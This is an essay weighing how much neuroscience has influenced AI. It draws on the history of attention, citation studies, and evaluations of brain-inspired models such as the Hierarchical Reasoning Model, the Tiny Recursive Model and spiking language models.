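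Transformers came from a different line of work, machine translation. In 2014, existing systems compressed a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and produced the translation from that list, which worked badly for long sentences. That year Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio described a system that could go back to the original sentence for each word it produced and give more weight to the relevant parts. They described this as a kind of search and called the model RNNsearch, but they also used the word "attention". The transformer, introduced in 2017, kept this mechanism and dropped the word-by-word processing around it.

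In a transformer, each word has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update word i, the network compares its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every word j, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the words. The network then averages the values using these weights. In "The kettle whistled until Tom moved it", if the comparison for "it" gives a score of 2 for "kettle" and 0 for "Tom", and we ignore the other words, the weights are e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, for "kettle" and 0.12 for "Tom". The network's representation of "it" therefore takes most of its content from "kettle".

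The review links the translation system to neuroscience through the idea that people can direct attention inwards, to the contents of memory, but it cites no brain finding as the source of the weighted average. The weighted average also serves a different purpose from visual attention. Visual attention is useful partly because it saves an animal from processing everything, an advantage the glimpse network shared. A standard transformer lacks that advantage because it compares every word with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for a 1,000-word passage.

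Judging by the evidence Hassabis and colleagues provide, attention in transformers is mostly a solution to an engineering problem, with a name borrowed from psychology. The brain may still have loosely inspired it by making the idea seem natural.

### Ideas that neuroscience took from elsewhere

Gershman's second claim is that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience. Dopamine is his clearest example. Convolutional networks are another, because neuroscientists such as DiCarlo now use them as models of the visual cortex that inspired them. Summerfield agrees, even though he co-wrote the 2017 review. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe a "minor revolution" in neuroscience, in which researchers have drawn new theories of perception, thought and action from deep networks.

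Gershman also notes that neuroscientists took models of efficient coding from information theory, models of spatial vision from Fourier analysis, and models of memory from statistical mechanics. These ideas came from engineering, mathematics and physics rather than AI. They support his view that people rarely get a theory just by looking at neurons, but they are little evidence of how much neuroscience and AI have taken from each other.

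Models of memory also show how hard it is to assign an idea to one field. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that could recover a whole memory from a fragment of it, as you might recall a song from its first few notes. He treated the network like a physical system that settles into a state of low energy. Hassabis and colleagues cite Hopfield's paper as an example of neuroscience giving AI the idea of retrieving a memory by its content. Gershman sees models of this type as an example of physics giving neuroscience a theory. Both descriptions are accurate, because Hopfield used the mathematics of physics to answer a question about the brain, and AI researchers used the result.

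Resemblance is also easy to mistake for influence. The 2017 review describes "close parallels" between early brain-inspired networks and the LSTM, a 1997 design that can hold information until it is needed. In the 2021 debate, Summerfield said that the LSTM looks very much like current theories of working memory in the prefrontal cortex. But current theories can't have inspired a network from 1997. He used the example to show how easily people can tell stories about brain research inspiring AI, and said that the real history wasn't that simple.

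### Whether loose inspiration still matters

Even if Gershman is right that the brain usually provided only a vague hint, that hint can be valuable if it determines which approach people persist with. Hassabis and colleagues argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any of them does. Engineers whose method isn't performing well enough have a reason to keep working on it if they learn that the brain relies on something similar.

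This is the best reply to Gershman because it holds even if AI took no mechanism from brain research. If ten unproven methods each needed ten years of work before anyone could tell whether they succeed, evidence that the brain uses one of them could lead researchers to choose that one.

Neural networks may be one of the main AI ideas that came from brain research. In the 1980s most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols according to logical rules. The parallel distributed processing group worked on networks instead, partly because the brain appeared to be noisy and to do many things at once. At first their networks handled only small problems. Anyone judging the networks by results alone could reasonably have given up on them long before computers were fast enough to show what they could do.

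The reply applies less well to reinforcement learning. The dopamine findings may have attracted people to the field, but engineers already had a good reason to persist with it because of the backgammon program.

Gershman doesn't deny that hints can help. In his 2024 paper he worries that if "inspiration" is defined loosely enough, saying that the brain inspired an algorithm means almost nothing. In the debate on Brain Inspired, he said that neuroscience's contribution had been "a little bit oversold". Summerfield described neuroscientists' models as "seeds", some of which might grow into something that works on a large scale. Gershman liked this, and compared cognitive neuroscience to a nagging parent whose advice is worth treating as a list of things to try. By the end they disagreed more about how often the advice is good than about what kind of help it is.

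It is hard to tell how much hints from brain research mattered, because we don't know what AI researchers would have done without them. Many of those researchers had a background in both fields. Rosenblatt was a psychologist and Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, so you can't easily separate the ideas they took from brain research from those they would have had anyway.

Independent discoveries such as Samuel's draughts program and Lin's experience replay are some evidence that engineers could have reached both ideas without studying the brain. Statisticians might also have arrived at something like neural networks by stacking one regression on top of another. But that might have taken them 20 years longer, in which case brain research made a large difference.

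Histories of AI tend to include the brain-inspired ideas that worked and leave out the ones that failed after years of effort. We can't tell whether the brain has been a better source of ideas than other fields, such as statistics or physics, without a record of the successes and failures from each.

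## Do AI researchers follow neuroscience today?

Most AI researchers probably don't follow neuroscience closely, judging by what they cite. In papers on language processing, the branch of AI that includes large language models, more than four-fifths of the references are to computer science and probably very few are to brain research. But Byrnes doesn't claim that most AI researchers follow neuroscience, and his claim could be true if only a few well-placed ones do.

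### How often AI papers cite other fields

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced the references in AI papers from 1950 onwards, using a large Microsoft database of academic publications. Early AI papers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. In their online summary, *evolution of AI* (2019), the team also mention a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science".

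The blog post *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024) describes a chart in which AI's citations of psychology peak in the mid-1960s and then fall steadily until 1990. The post's title is an exaggeration, because many AI papers still cite psychology.

Citation figures like these may also miss some of the influence of brain research. In 1989, when the AI field as a whole was citing psychology less and less, LeCun and his colleagues trained their convolutional network, using one of the most useful ideas AI has taken from brain research.

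*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) gives more precise numbers for language processing. It analyses the 3.1 million references in about 77,000 papers from the field's main online library, published between 1965 and 2022. Software had labelled each cited work with one or more of 23 fields, based on its title and abstract, and was right about 86% of the time.

The average paper had about 41 references. The last column of this table is that number multiplied by each field's share, and the last row is the remainder after the named fields are subtracted.

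| Field of the cited work | Share of references | Average number per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% | 33.2 |
| Linguistics | 7.6% | 3.1 |
| Mathematics | 2.8% | 1.1 |
| Psychology | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| Sociology | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| The other 18 fields together | 4.2% | 1.7 |

Neuroscience isn't one of the 23 fields, so the software would probably have labelled a study of the hippocampus as biology, medicine or psychology. Psychology and the 18 other fields add up to 6.8%, or fewer than three references per paper. The share for neuroscience must be much smaller, because that total also includes the rest of psychology and fields such as engineering, law, education and business. The main weakness of this estimate is that the software may have labelled some computational neuroscience as computer science or mathematics.

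Language processing has also become more dependent on computer science, which received about 54% of its references in 1990 and 83% in 2020. Wahle and colleagues measure the variety of a field's references with the index

D = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of references that go to each field. If half of a paper's references go to computer science and half to psychology, D = 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If the split is 90 to 10, D = 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Between 1980 and 2020 the index for language processing fell by 0.18, while the average across all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

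Part of the change is normal for a young, growing field. In 1980, only 5% of references in language-processing papers were to other language-processing papers, partly because there weren't many to cite. By 2020 the share was 40%, and by 2022 language-processing papers cited their own field about as much as papers in the average field do. But the share of their references that go to psychology is 5 percentage points below the average across fields, although that average includes psychologists citing other psychologists.

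Machine translation papers cite their own area more than papers in any other part of language processing do, with 65.7% of their citations going to other machine translation work. The attention mechanism used in transformers came from this area. The figure covers decades of papers and can't show what inspired any one of them, but it fits the view that attention was mostly an engineering solution.

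Before 2000, the most-cited language-processing papers tended to draw on a wider range of fields than the rest, but among papers from 2010 to 2020, the most-cited ones drew on a narrower range.

AI researchers who work on robots or reinforcement learning may well cite brain research more often than those who work on language processing. Digital Science, a research technology company, mapped citations among 172 research fields from 2014 to 2023 and found that AI was closest to computational mathematics, closer even than to machine learning. But the map kept only fields that received more than 10% of another field's citations, so it wouldn't show neuroscience if 3% of AI's references went there.

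### What language-model papers use psychology for

Papers about large language models cite psychology fairly often. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started with 25,843 papers from seven leading AI conferences and journals, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,962 that mentioned language models in the title or abstract, 1,006, or about a quarter, cited at least one psychology paper. The true proportion is probably higher, because the study left out psychology papers that its database also classed as computer science. That rule would exclude some computational models of the mind, which are among the psychology papers most relevant to AI.

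Jiang and colleagues used software to sort the 2,544 psychology papers into six groups by topic. One of the two most-cited groups, which they call "Neural Mechanisms", covers brain imaging, memory, and computer models of learning. The group's high citation count is weaker evidence that AI researchers read about the brain than it seems, because of which papers in the group they cite most.

Three of the ten psychology papers that language-model researchers cite most are in this group. One is about whether chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and another is about whether autistic children have one. The third, from 1999, is about artificial neural networks that forget an old task when they learn a new one. None of them is a study of neurons. An AI researcher might use the chimpanzee paper as a source for a psychological test rather than a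 brain mechanism, for example to check whether a language model understands that Maria will look for her keys in the drawer where she left them, even though her son has since moved them.

The other leading group covers psychological measurement and decision-making. The two most-cited psychology papers of all belong to it, and both are about measuring how well people agree when they sort things into categories. For two people, the usual measure is

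κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is how often they agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people label 100 chatbot replies as polite or rude. If they agree on 80, and chance alone would have produced 50 agreements, κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. An AI researcher can cite the source of this formula without having the slightest interest in how the mind works.

Jiang and colleagues report that citations of psychology began rising quickly around March 2023, rose sharply that July, and grew more slowly by late 2024. They suggest that the release of GPT-4 and then of Llama 2, a model researchers could download and modify, made people curious about how such models work. If so, researchers used psychology to understand existing models rather than to design them. But the sample begins in 2023, so it can't show how often earlier language-model papers cited psychology.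 The total would also have grown anyway as more people wrote papers about language models.

Psychology may sometimes affect how researchers build these systems. Jiang and colleagues counted 70 citations connected with *self-regulated learning*, a theory about how students set goals, monitor their progress and reflect on the results. They say it has inspired language models that improve their own answers, for example by writing a program, checking it and fixing the mistakes.

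That count is less impressive than it sounds, because an AI paper could be included without using the theory. The team had a language model read the title and abstract of each psychology paper and decide whether it involved the theory, then counted every AI paper that cited one of the matches. A programmer could also easily think of asking a model to check its own work without reading educational psychology. At best, the theory loosely inspired the AI work, and it comes from psychology rather than biology.

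### Why citations can mislead

Two of Jiang and colleagues' references show how an AI paper can cite research on the brain or mind without taking anything from it.

They compare methods that adapt a large model by changing only a small number of parameters to *synaptic plasticity*, the strengthening and weakening of connections between neurons, and cite a 2008 neuroscience paper. One such method, low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's existing table of connection strengths W alone and learns a correction to it:

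W′ = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so the method has to learn only 16,000 numbers. This saves a lot of memory, which is reason enough to use it. The resemblance to the brain is also weak, though a count of neuroscience references would still include this one. Jiang and colleagues say that in the brain only specific pathways change, whereas multiplying B by A usually produces a correction to all million connections.

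They also say that psychological research on selective attention, some of it from the 1950s, inspired the attention mechanism in transformers. Yet their introduction gives "attention" as an example of a word that means different things in the two fields. A citation that other people added years later is not evidence that the mechanism's designers took the idea from psychology.

Citation counts can also miss real influence. An engineer who uses a convolutional network today has no reason to cite Hubel and Wiesel. She will probably cite a recent network, whose designers cited an earlier one, and so on back to Fukushima. Wahle and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it explains the trend, because other fields are also growing and haven't narrowed in the same way.

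A reader of the 2024 blog post suggested another explanation by comparing AI to aviation, where papers probably cited ornithology much less after the Wright brothers. If AI engineers have already taken what they need from the brain, they have little reason to keep reading about it. The blogger replied that these engineers still need psychology to support claims that machines are overtaking people, since they may not know what people can do. That is a fair criticism of how AI researchers talk about AGI, but it doesn't show that they need psychology to build it.

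Averages are a particularly poor test of Byrnes's claim, because one reader can be enough to bring an idea from neuroscience into AI. Suppose one engineer in a thousand reads about how synapses protect old memories and turns the idea into a technique that the other 999 use. They would cite her paper rather than the experiments on synapses, so neuroscience's share of AI's references would hardly change. Something like this may have happened with elastic weight consolidation.

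### How far AI has spread within neuroscience

Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite direction of influence, from AI to neuroscience, in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*. They collected about 856,000 papers from 421 neuroscience journals, published between 1970 and 2019, and kept only those with at least ten references and ten citations. They counted a paper as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a term from a list of AI keywords.

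By this measure, 26,374 papers, or about 3%, were related to AI. The share levelled off around 1995, grew quickly from 2007, and reached about 10% at the end of the period. Many of these papers have nothing to do with building AI. For example, a paper that used a neural network to find tumours in brain scans would count.

The team then ranked the disciplines that AI-related papers and the other papers cited most, and compared the two lists. AI-related papers relied much more on computer science, physics, statistics and engineering. The lists have grown more alike since 1970, but AI-related papers still draw on a set of technical fields that matter much less to the rest of neuroscience.

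Fontaine and colleagues also looked at which disciplines cited the papers. This is their closest measure of whether AI researchers read neuroscience. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and engineers have shown more interest in the AI-related papers than in the others. But one of the 421 journals is *Neurocomputing*, which one database lists under both neuroscience and computer science and another lists only under computer science. An engineer citing another engineer's paper in that journal can therefore look like computer science citing neuroscience.

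The paper's data on authors give a rough idea of how many people work in both fields. Of 886,074 authors, 188,325 had written at least one AI-related paper, or about 21% (the published figure is 16%, but it doesn't match the paper's own counts). Only 5,400 authors, or 0.6% of the total, had AI-related papers as half or more of their work. The authors who did most of the AI research had generally trained in technical subjects and then moved into neuroscience, while those who had trained in neuroscience usually wrote only a few AI-related papers.

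Since 1970, researchers who write AI-related papers have, as a group, become more isolated from other neuroscientists, in the sense that the two groups write fewer papers together than they would if people chose their co-authors at random. This could limit neuroscience's influence on AI. If engineers learn about the brain mainly from colleagues who work in both fields, they may hear little about what most neuroscientists are discovering.

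Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, mapped neuroscience using nearly the same collection of papers. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, and another program reduced those numbers to a point on a flat map, placing papers with similar wording close together. The points formed nine clusters.

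The largest share of AI-related papers, 36%, was in a cluster on brain networks and neurological disorders such as epilepsy and schizophrenia. Another 24% were in a broad cluster on the biology of the central nervous system, and 22.5% were in a small, dense cluster on the mathematics of neural networks, which Fontaine thinks may correspond to computational neuroscience. This mathematical cluster was most closely linked to the research on neurological disorders, which suggests that many researchers who brought AI into neuroscience were more interested in disease than in building intelligent machines.

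Fontaine also measured how widely other neuroscientists used each paper. If N papers cite it, at distances d₁ to d_N on the map, its spread is

spread = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N] / d_max

where d_max is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. Suppose four papers cite an article, three of them at a distance of 1 and one at a distance of 5, and the farthest paper is 10 away. The spread is √(28/4) / 10, or about 0.26. If all four were at a distance of 1, it would be only 0.1.

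Since the 1990s, AI-related papers have generally spread less widely than other neuroscience papers. Their spread fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, even as deep learning was becoming popular across the sciences. A method that worked for epilepsy, for example, was cited mostly by papers on similar subjects. These findings come from a study that covers only neuroscience journals, so they can't show how widely the same ideas spread in AI, where researchers publish mainly at conferences.

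### What researchers want, and what laboratories do

In 2022, Julian Michael and his colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing. According to Wahle and colleagues, most respondents said the field should make more use of insights from other relevant disciplines, but thought the research community as a whole didn't care about this. One possible explanation is that many people privately wanted to read more widely but saw little reward for it. However, this is an easy view to endorse in a survey, and the finding isn't specific to neuroscience.

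Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that the brain is "not top of mind" for most computer scientists, whereas many neuroscientists think about AI. This is a journalist's judgement, not a count, but it fits the citation data and Stachenfeld's account of how neuroscience shrank at DeepMind.

DeepMind's founders were interested in neuroscience, so it should have been the large AI company most likely to keep using new findings about the brain. The decline of its neuroscience work is therefore stronger evidence against Byrnes than the average researcher's habits are. But neuroscience may still have had more to offer. Scaling up transformers was producing results so quickly that a company might have moved its researchers onto that even if it expected brain research to help eventually.

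Byrnes is right that some prominent people in AI take neuroscience seriously. LeCun and Bengio, for example, signed the NeuroAI proposal. Their signatures show that they think brain research can help AI, but not how much of it they read or whether it has changed anything they built. Companies also don't have to publish the reasons for their design choices, so one could be using a recent finding about the brain without outsiders knowing.

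AI researchers can also use decades-old findings about the brain without following the current literature, because textbooks cover them. New discoveries could reach AI through textbooks too, but that might take decades.

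## Do designs borrowed from the brain improve today's AI systems?

Some designs borrowed from the brain do improve today's AI systems, but the best-measured gain so far is in energy use rather than ability. In the most famous recent example, a small model beat much larger ones on a reasoning test, but its brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little to the score.

A new system usually differs from older ones in several ways at once, so its success doesn't show that the brain-inspired part was responsible. Suppose engineers give a warehouse robot a memory modelled on the hippocampus and also train it for twice as long. The share of parcels it puts in the right place rises from 50% to 70%. To measure the memory's effect, they could run an ablation by giving the old design the longer training too. If the old design reaches 68%, the memory added only 2 percentage points. The two versions also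 need similar computing power and equally careful tuning, since differences in either could affect the results.

An ablation can show whether a part helps, but it can't show whether anyone needed neuroscience to think of it. A simpler method may also later work about as well, as happened with the image classifier that IARPA's researchers trained on mouse recordings.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

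In June 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published a design for solving puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do. It also cites the brain's rhythms, which include slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100).

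Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) therefore has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed work. Each module keeps a list of numbers, its state, which it updates like this:

z_fast(i) = f_fast(z_fast(i − 1), z_slow(i − 1), x)

z_slow(i) = f_slow(z_slow(i − 1), z_fast(i)) at every T-th step, and otherwise stays the same

Here x is the puzzle and i counts the steps. In the main experiments, the fast module updated twice for each update of the slow one. In a Sudoku, the slow module is meant to direct the overall strategy while the fast one searches for digits that fit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two modules don't correspond to particular brain rhythms.

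HRM also has an outer loop. After the two modules produce an answer, the model feeds their states back in and runs again, up to 16 times. During training, it gets a correction after every attempt and learns when to stop.

HRM has only 27 million parameters, and its designers trained it on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, without any internet text. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far more general system, scored 34.5%. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus, while the language models in the comparison solved none.

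Wang and colleagues compared HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size, which scored about half as high on ARC-AGI-1. But HRM differed from that transformer in both its hierarchy and its rule for when to stop, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the hierarchy contributed.

They also looked for a resemblance to the brain inside the trained model. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in, using the participation ratio

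PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If activity varies equally in four directions, PR = 4² / 4 = 4. If it varies in only one, PR = 1. The slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast one about 30, so the slow module's was three times as high. In the mouse cortex, the ratio in higher areas is about 2.25 times that in lower ones. An untrained copy of HRM showed no such difference.

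Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. A network could develop the same pattern without the pattern helping it solve puzzles.

### What happened without the hierarchy

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, checked both HRM's score and the explanation for it. According to its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM solved 32% of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that aren't available online, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress.

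ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept the rest of the training process the same. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without being tuned for the task. When both models made only one attempt at each puzzle, they did equally well. HRM also used more computing power than the transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

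The outer loop mattered much more. A single round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one attempt to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 attempts scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single attempt, even when each got only one attempt in the test.

Brain researchers at MIT reached a similar conclusion about the hierarchy. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the fast one from four layers to eight. The modified model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and a run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

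Wang and colleagues also linked the outer loop to the brain. They related its repeated corrections to evidence that brain rhythms regulate when learning occurs, and its stopping rule to the difference between quick and deliberate thinking. But ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, an earlier engineering design, already had a refinement loop and a similar stopping rule. At most, the brain gave HRM's designers a reason to combine existing engineering methods.

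HRM's ability to learn from little data is also less impressive than it sounds. Its designers made up to 1,000 rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of each ARC puzzle, though ARC Prize found that about 300 would have been enough. The model also trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the answers it had to produce. The rules allowed this, but HRM identifies each puzzle by a code that it learns during training, so unlike a person, it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

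### A smaller model without the biology

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, went further and removed nearly every feature of HRM that Wang and colleagues had justified by citing the brain. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), developed at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, uses one network with two layers, whereas HRM uses two networks with four layers each.

TRM keeps two lists of numbers, but Jolicoeur-Martineau explains them without a hierarchy. One, y, is the current answer, and the other, z, works like rough notes. The network repeats the first of these steps several times, then does the second:

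z ← f(x, y, z)

y ← f(y, z)

In a Sudoku, y is the grid as filled in so far, and z holds whatever the network needs to improve it. If the model didn't keep z between attempts, it would have no record of how it had reached its answer. It also needs to keep y, because otherwise it would have to store the answer in z. This explains why two lists work better than one, and the explanation doesn't require one list to act as a planner and the other as a worker.

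The smaller model did better on all four tests. The ARC scores below are for the public puzzles, so they aren't comparable with ARC Prize's 32% and 2%.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| Very hard Sudokus | 55.0% | 74.7% |

Another version of TRM, which replaces attention with a simpler operation, solved 87.4% of the Sudokus but none of the mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau tested changes to that version one at a time. Going back to two separate networks cut the Sudoku score to 82.4%. Splitting the notes into several lists, which is closer to a hierarchy of timescales, cut it to 77.6%.

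The largest effect came from how the model learned. HRM sends its error signal back through only the last two of its six steps. Wang and colleagues chose this shortcut partly to save memory and partly because they think a brain is unlikely to store its whole history of activity and work backwards through it. TRM solved 56.5% of the Sudokus with the same shortcut, and 87.4% when Jolicoeur-Martineau sent the error back through a complete cycle of steps. The more brain-like method scored about 31 points lower, but it needs less memory, and some larger versions of TRM ran out of memory without it.

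The TRM paper won first prize among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). TRM is small, but it uses the same few parameters over and over, so running it takes more computation than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that this reuse mainly makes a model smaller and doesn't reduce the number of sequential calculations to match. TRM also answers up to 1,000 altered versions of each ARC puzzle and submits the most common answers.

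### Spiking neurons and energy

*Spiking* is the clearest case in which borrowing from the brain helped. A biological neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and uses much less energy between them. In an ordinary artificial network, every unit passes on a number at every step, and the chip multiplies it by a connection strength even when the number is zero.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation convert these numbers into spikes. If a unit's output is 3, a suitable chip can add the connection strength three times instead of multiplying by 3, and addition takes much less energy than multiplication. If the output is 0, the chip can skip the calculation.

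In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) used this method in two language models converted from an existing transformer made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Adding spikes did not make either model more capable. The smaller model's average score on seven measures fell from 70.0% to 68.8%, and the larger one's from 73.0% to 71.3%. They also stored the connection strengths less precisely when they added the spikes, so the spikes may not account for the whole loss.

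They then estimated the energy saved. The average unit sent 1.13 spikes, and each addition takes about 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so

1.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034 picojoules

An ordinary 8-bit multiplication and addition uses about 0.23 picojoules, so the saving is 85%. Pan and colleagues warn that this estimate assumes idealised hardware.

The same group later ran a more realistic test in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). They designed a circuit for spiking and simulated it in detail, using real data from the network. At one clock speed, the circuit drew 161 milliwatts, 48% less than the 310 milliwatts an ordinary 8-bit circuit drew. At twice that speed, it drew 46.5% less. With spikes, the model's average score on eight tests fell only from 63.9% to 63.5%, although the transformer it came from scored 65.9%.

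This is a substantial gain against a fair baseline, because 8-bit arithmetic is already efficient, but it is much smaller than the 85% in the earlier estimate. Power is energy per second, so the energy saved on each answer also depends on how long the two circuits take. The simulation covered only the arithmetic circuit, while a complete device also uses energy to move data in and out of memory.

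I would count spiking as direct transfer of a much simplified mechanism, since engineers took from neurons the idea of staying idle between spikes. They left out most of the other things neurons do. For example, a biological neuron's charge leaks away over time, and Pan and colleagues dropped this leak because it made large models harder to train.

Two other claims about SpikingBrain have little to do with spikes. The first is that, with inputs of a million tokens (words or parts of words), the smaller 2025 model began its answer 26.5 times as fast as an ordinary transformer. It was faster because it didn't compare every token with every other. The group likens this to the way human memory compresses the past, but engineers had already developed such shortcuts to save computing power.

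The second is that the 2025 models needed less than 2% of the usual training data. They needed so little because the transformer they were converted from had already trained on 18 trillion tokens. The conversion took little additional data, but this doesn't show that the models learn from less data overall, as a child does.

### Timing and lasting memory

Other designs borrow from the brain to try to make AI more capable. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built one around the timing of neural activity. Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, helped create the design. It is described in *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) and gives each artificial neuron its own small network, which takes in the neuron's recent inputs instead of only the latest one.

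The model then bases its decisions on which neurons are active together. Leaving out a factor that controls how much older activity counts, the synchronisation between neurons i and j after t steps is

S(i, j) = zᵢ(1)zⱼ(1) + zᵢ(2)zⱼ(2) + … + zᵢ(t)zⱼ(t)

where z is a neuron's activity at each step. If two neurons both follow the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, then S = 2. If one follows 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other 0, 1, 0, 1, then S = 0. Their average activity is the same in both cases, so only the timing tells the two apart.

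Darlow and colleagues tested the design on recognising images, solving mazes and sorting numbers, among other tasks. They wanted to share the idea rather than set records. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), which builds on their work, reports that giving neurons their own networks made their activity more varied and helped with reasoning tasks. This result is more useful than a score for the whole system because it concerns one borrowed part. But the private networks also add parameters, so a fair test of their effect would have to give the ordinary model the same number of parameters.

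Language models stop learning after training, and Google researchers have tried to fix this. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare these models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past but can't form new lasting memories. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every new word, but the connections that hold long-term knowledge don't change after training.

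Behrouz and colleagues' model, Hope, has parts that update at many different rates. If a user taught it a few words of a language it had never seen, the fastest parts would learn the words at once but soon lose them, while slower parts would change less and keep them longer. The researchers motivate this design with the brain's fast and slow rhythms, and report promising results on learning a new language and other tests of continual learning.

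HRM's designers appealed to the same rhythms, but its fast and slow modules made little difference to its performance. That is a good reason to compare Hope with an otherwise identical model whose parts all update at the same rate, instead of relying on the analogy with the brain. It isn't direct evidence against Hope, because HRM's modules differ in how often they revise their work on one puzzle, while Hope's parts differ in how often they learn.

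### Sutton's argument against building in knowledge

Richard Sutton, who did much to develop temporal-difference learning, gave a general reason to doubt designs like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over 70 years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into a system, which helped at first. Each time, computing then became cheaper, and a more general method that could use more of it did better.

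In chess, many researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a program that searched through huge numbers of moves beat the world champion in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. He thought the contents of minds are far too complex to write in by hand, so researchers should build only methods that can discover them.

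If he is right, a brain-inspired part may help a small model but stop helping, or even hurt performance, as the model grows. HRM's hierarchy looks like an example, since it was a guess about how reasoning should be organised.

But Sutton argues against building in knowledge, and the brain's learning rule may itself be a general method. A child is born knowing neither Finnish nor chess and can learn either. Engineers who copied the rule that makes this possible would be building in a way to discover things, which is what Sutton recommends. He also mentions convolution approvingly as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep, and engineers got that idea partly from the visual cortex.

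This seems right to me, but the brain's learning rule might not improve with more computing power as reliably as backpropagation has. Evolution had to find a rule that works with slow, noisy cells and very little energy. Chips don't have the same limits, so some of the rule may be a compromise that engineers don't need. HRM's shortcut in training was a compromise of this kind. People may also learn quickly partly because evolution gave them useful assumptions about the world, in which case copying the learning rule alone wouldn't be enough.

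Researchers could test this by building brain-inspired and ordinary models at several sizes. If the brain-inspired design leads by 10 points when both are small but by only 1 point when both are a hundred times larger, it was mostly a substitute for computing power. If its lead stays the same or grows, Sutton's argument gives no reason to avoid it. The results from TRM don't settle the question yet. Doubling its layers lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%, probably because it had too few puzzles to learn from. Jolicoeur-Martineau says researchers still need to work out how such models should scale.

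### How far mainstream systems have come

HRM's lead over large language models was narrow and short-lived. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison includes xAI's Grok 4, which scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, well above HRM and TRM. ARC Prize has since verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task, and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

HRM's verified score of 32% cost $1.48 per task. Comparing this with Gemini's cost is unfair to HRM in one way, because HRM's figure includes all its training, while Gemini's leaves out what Google had already spent on training the model. HRM and TRM still perform remarkably well for their size. But language models had not reached their limit on this kind of reasoning when HRM got its score in 2025.

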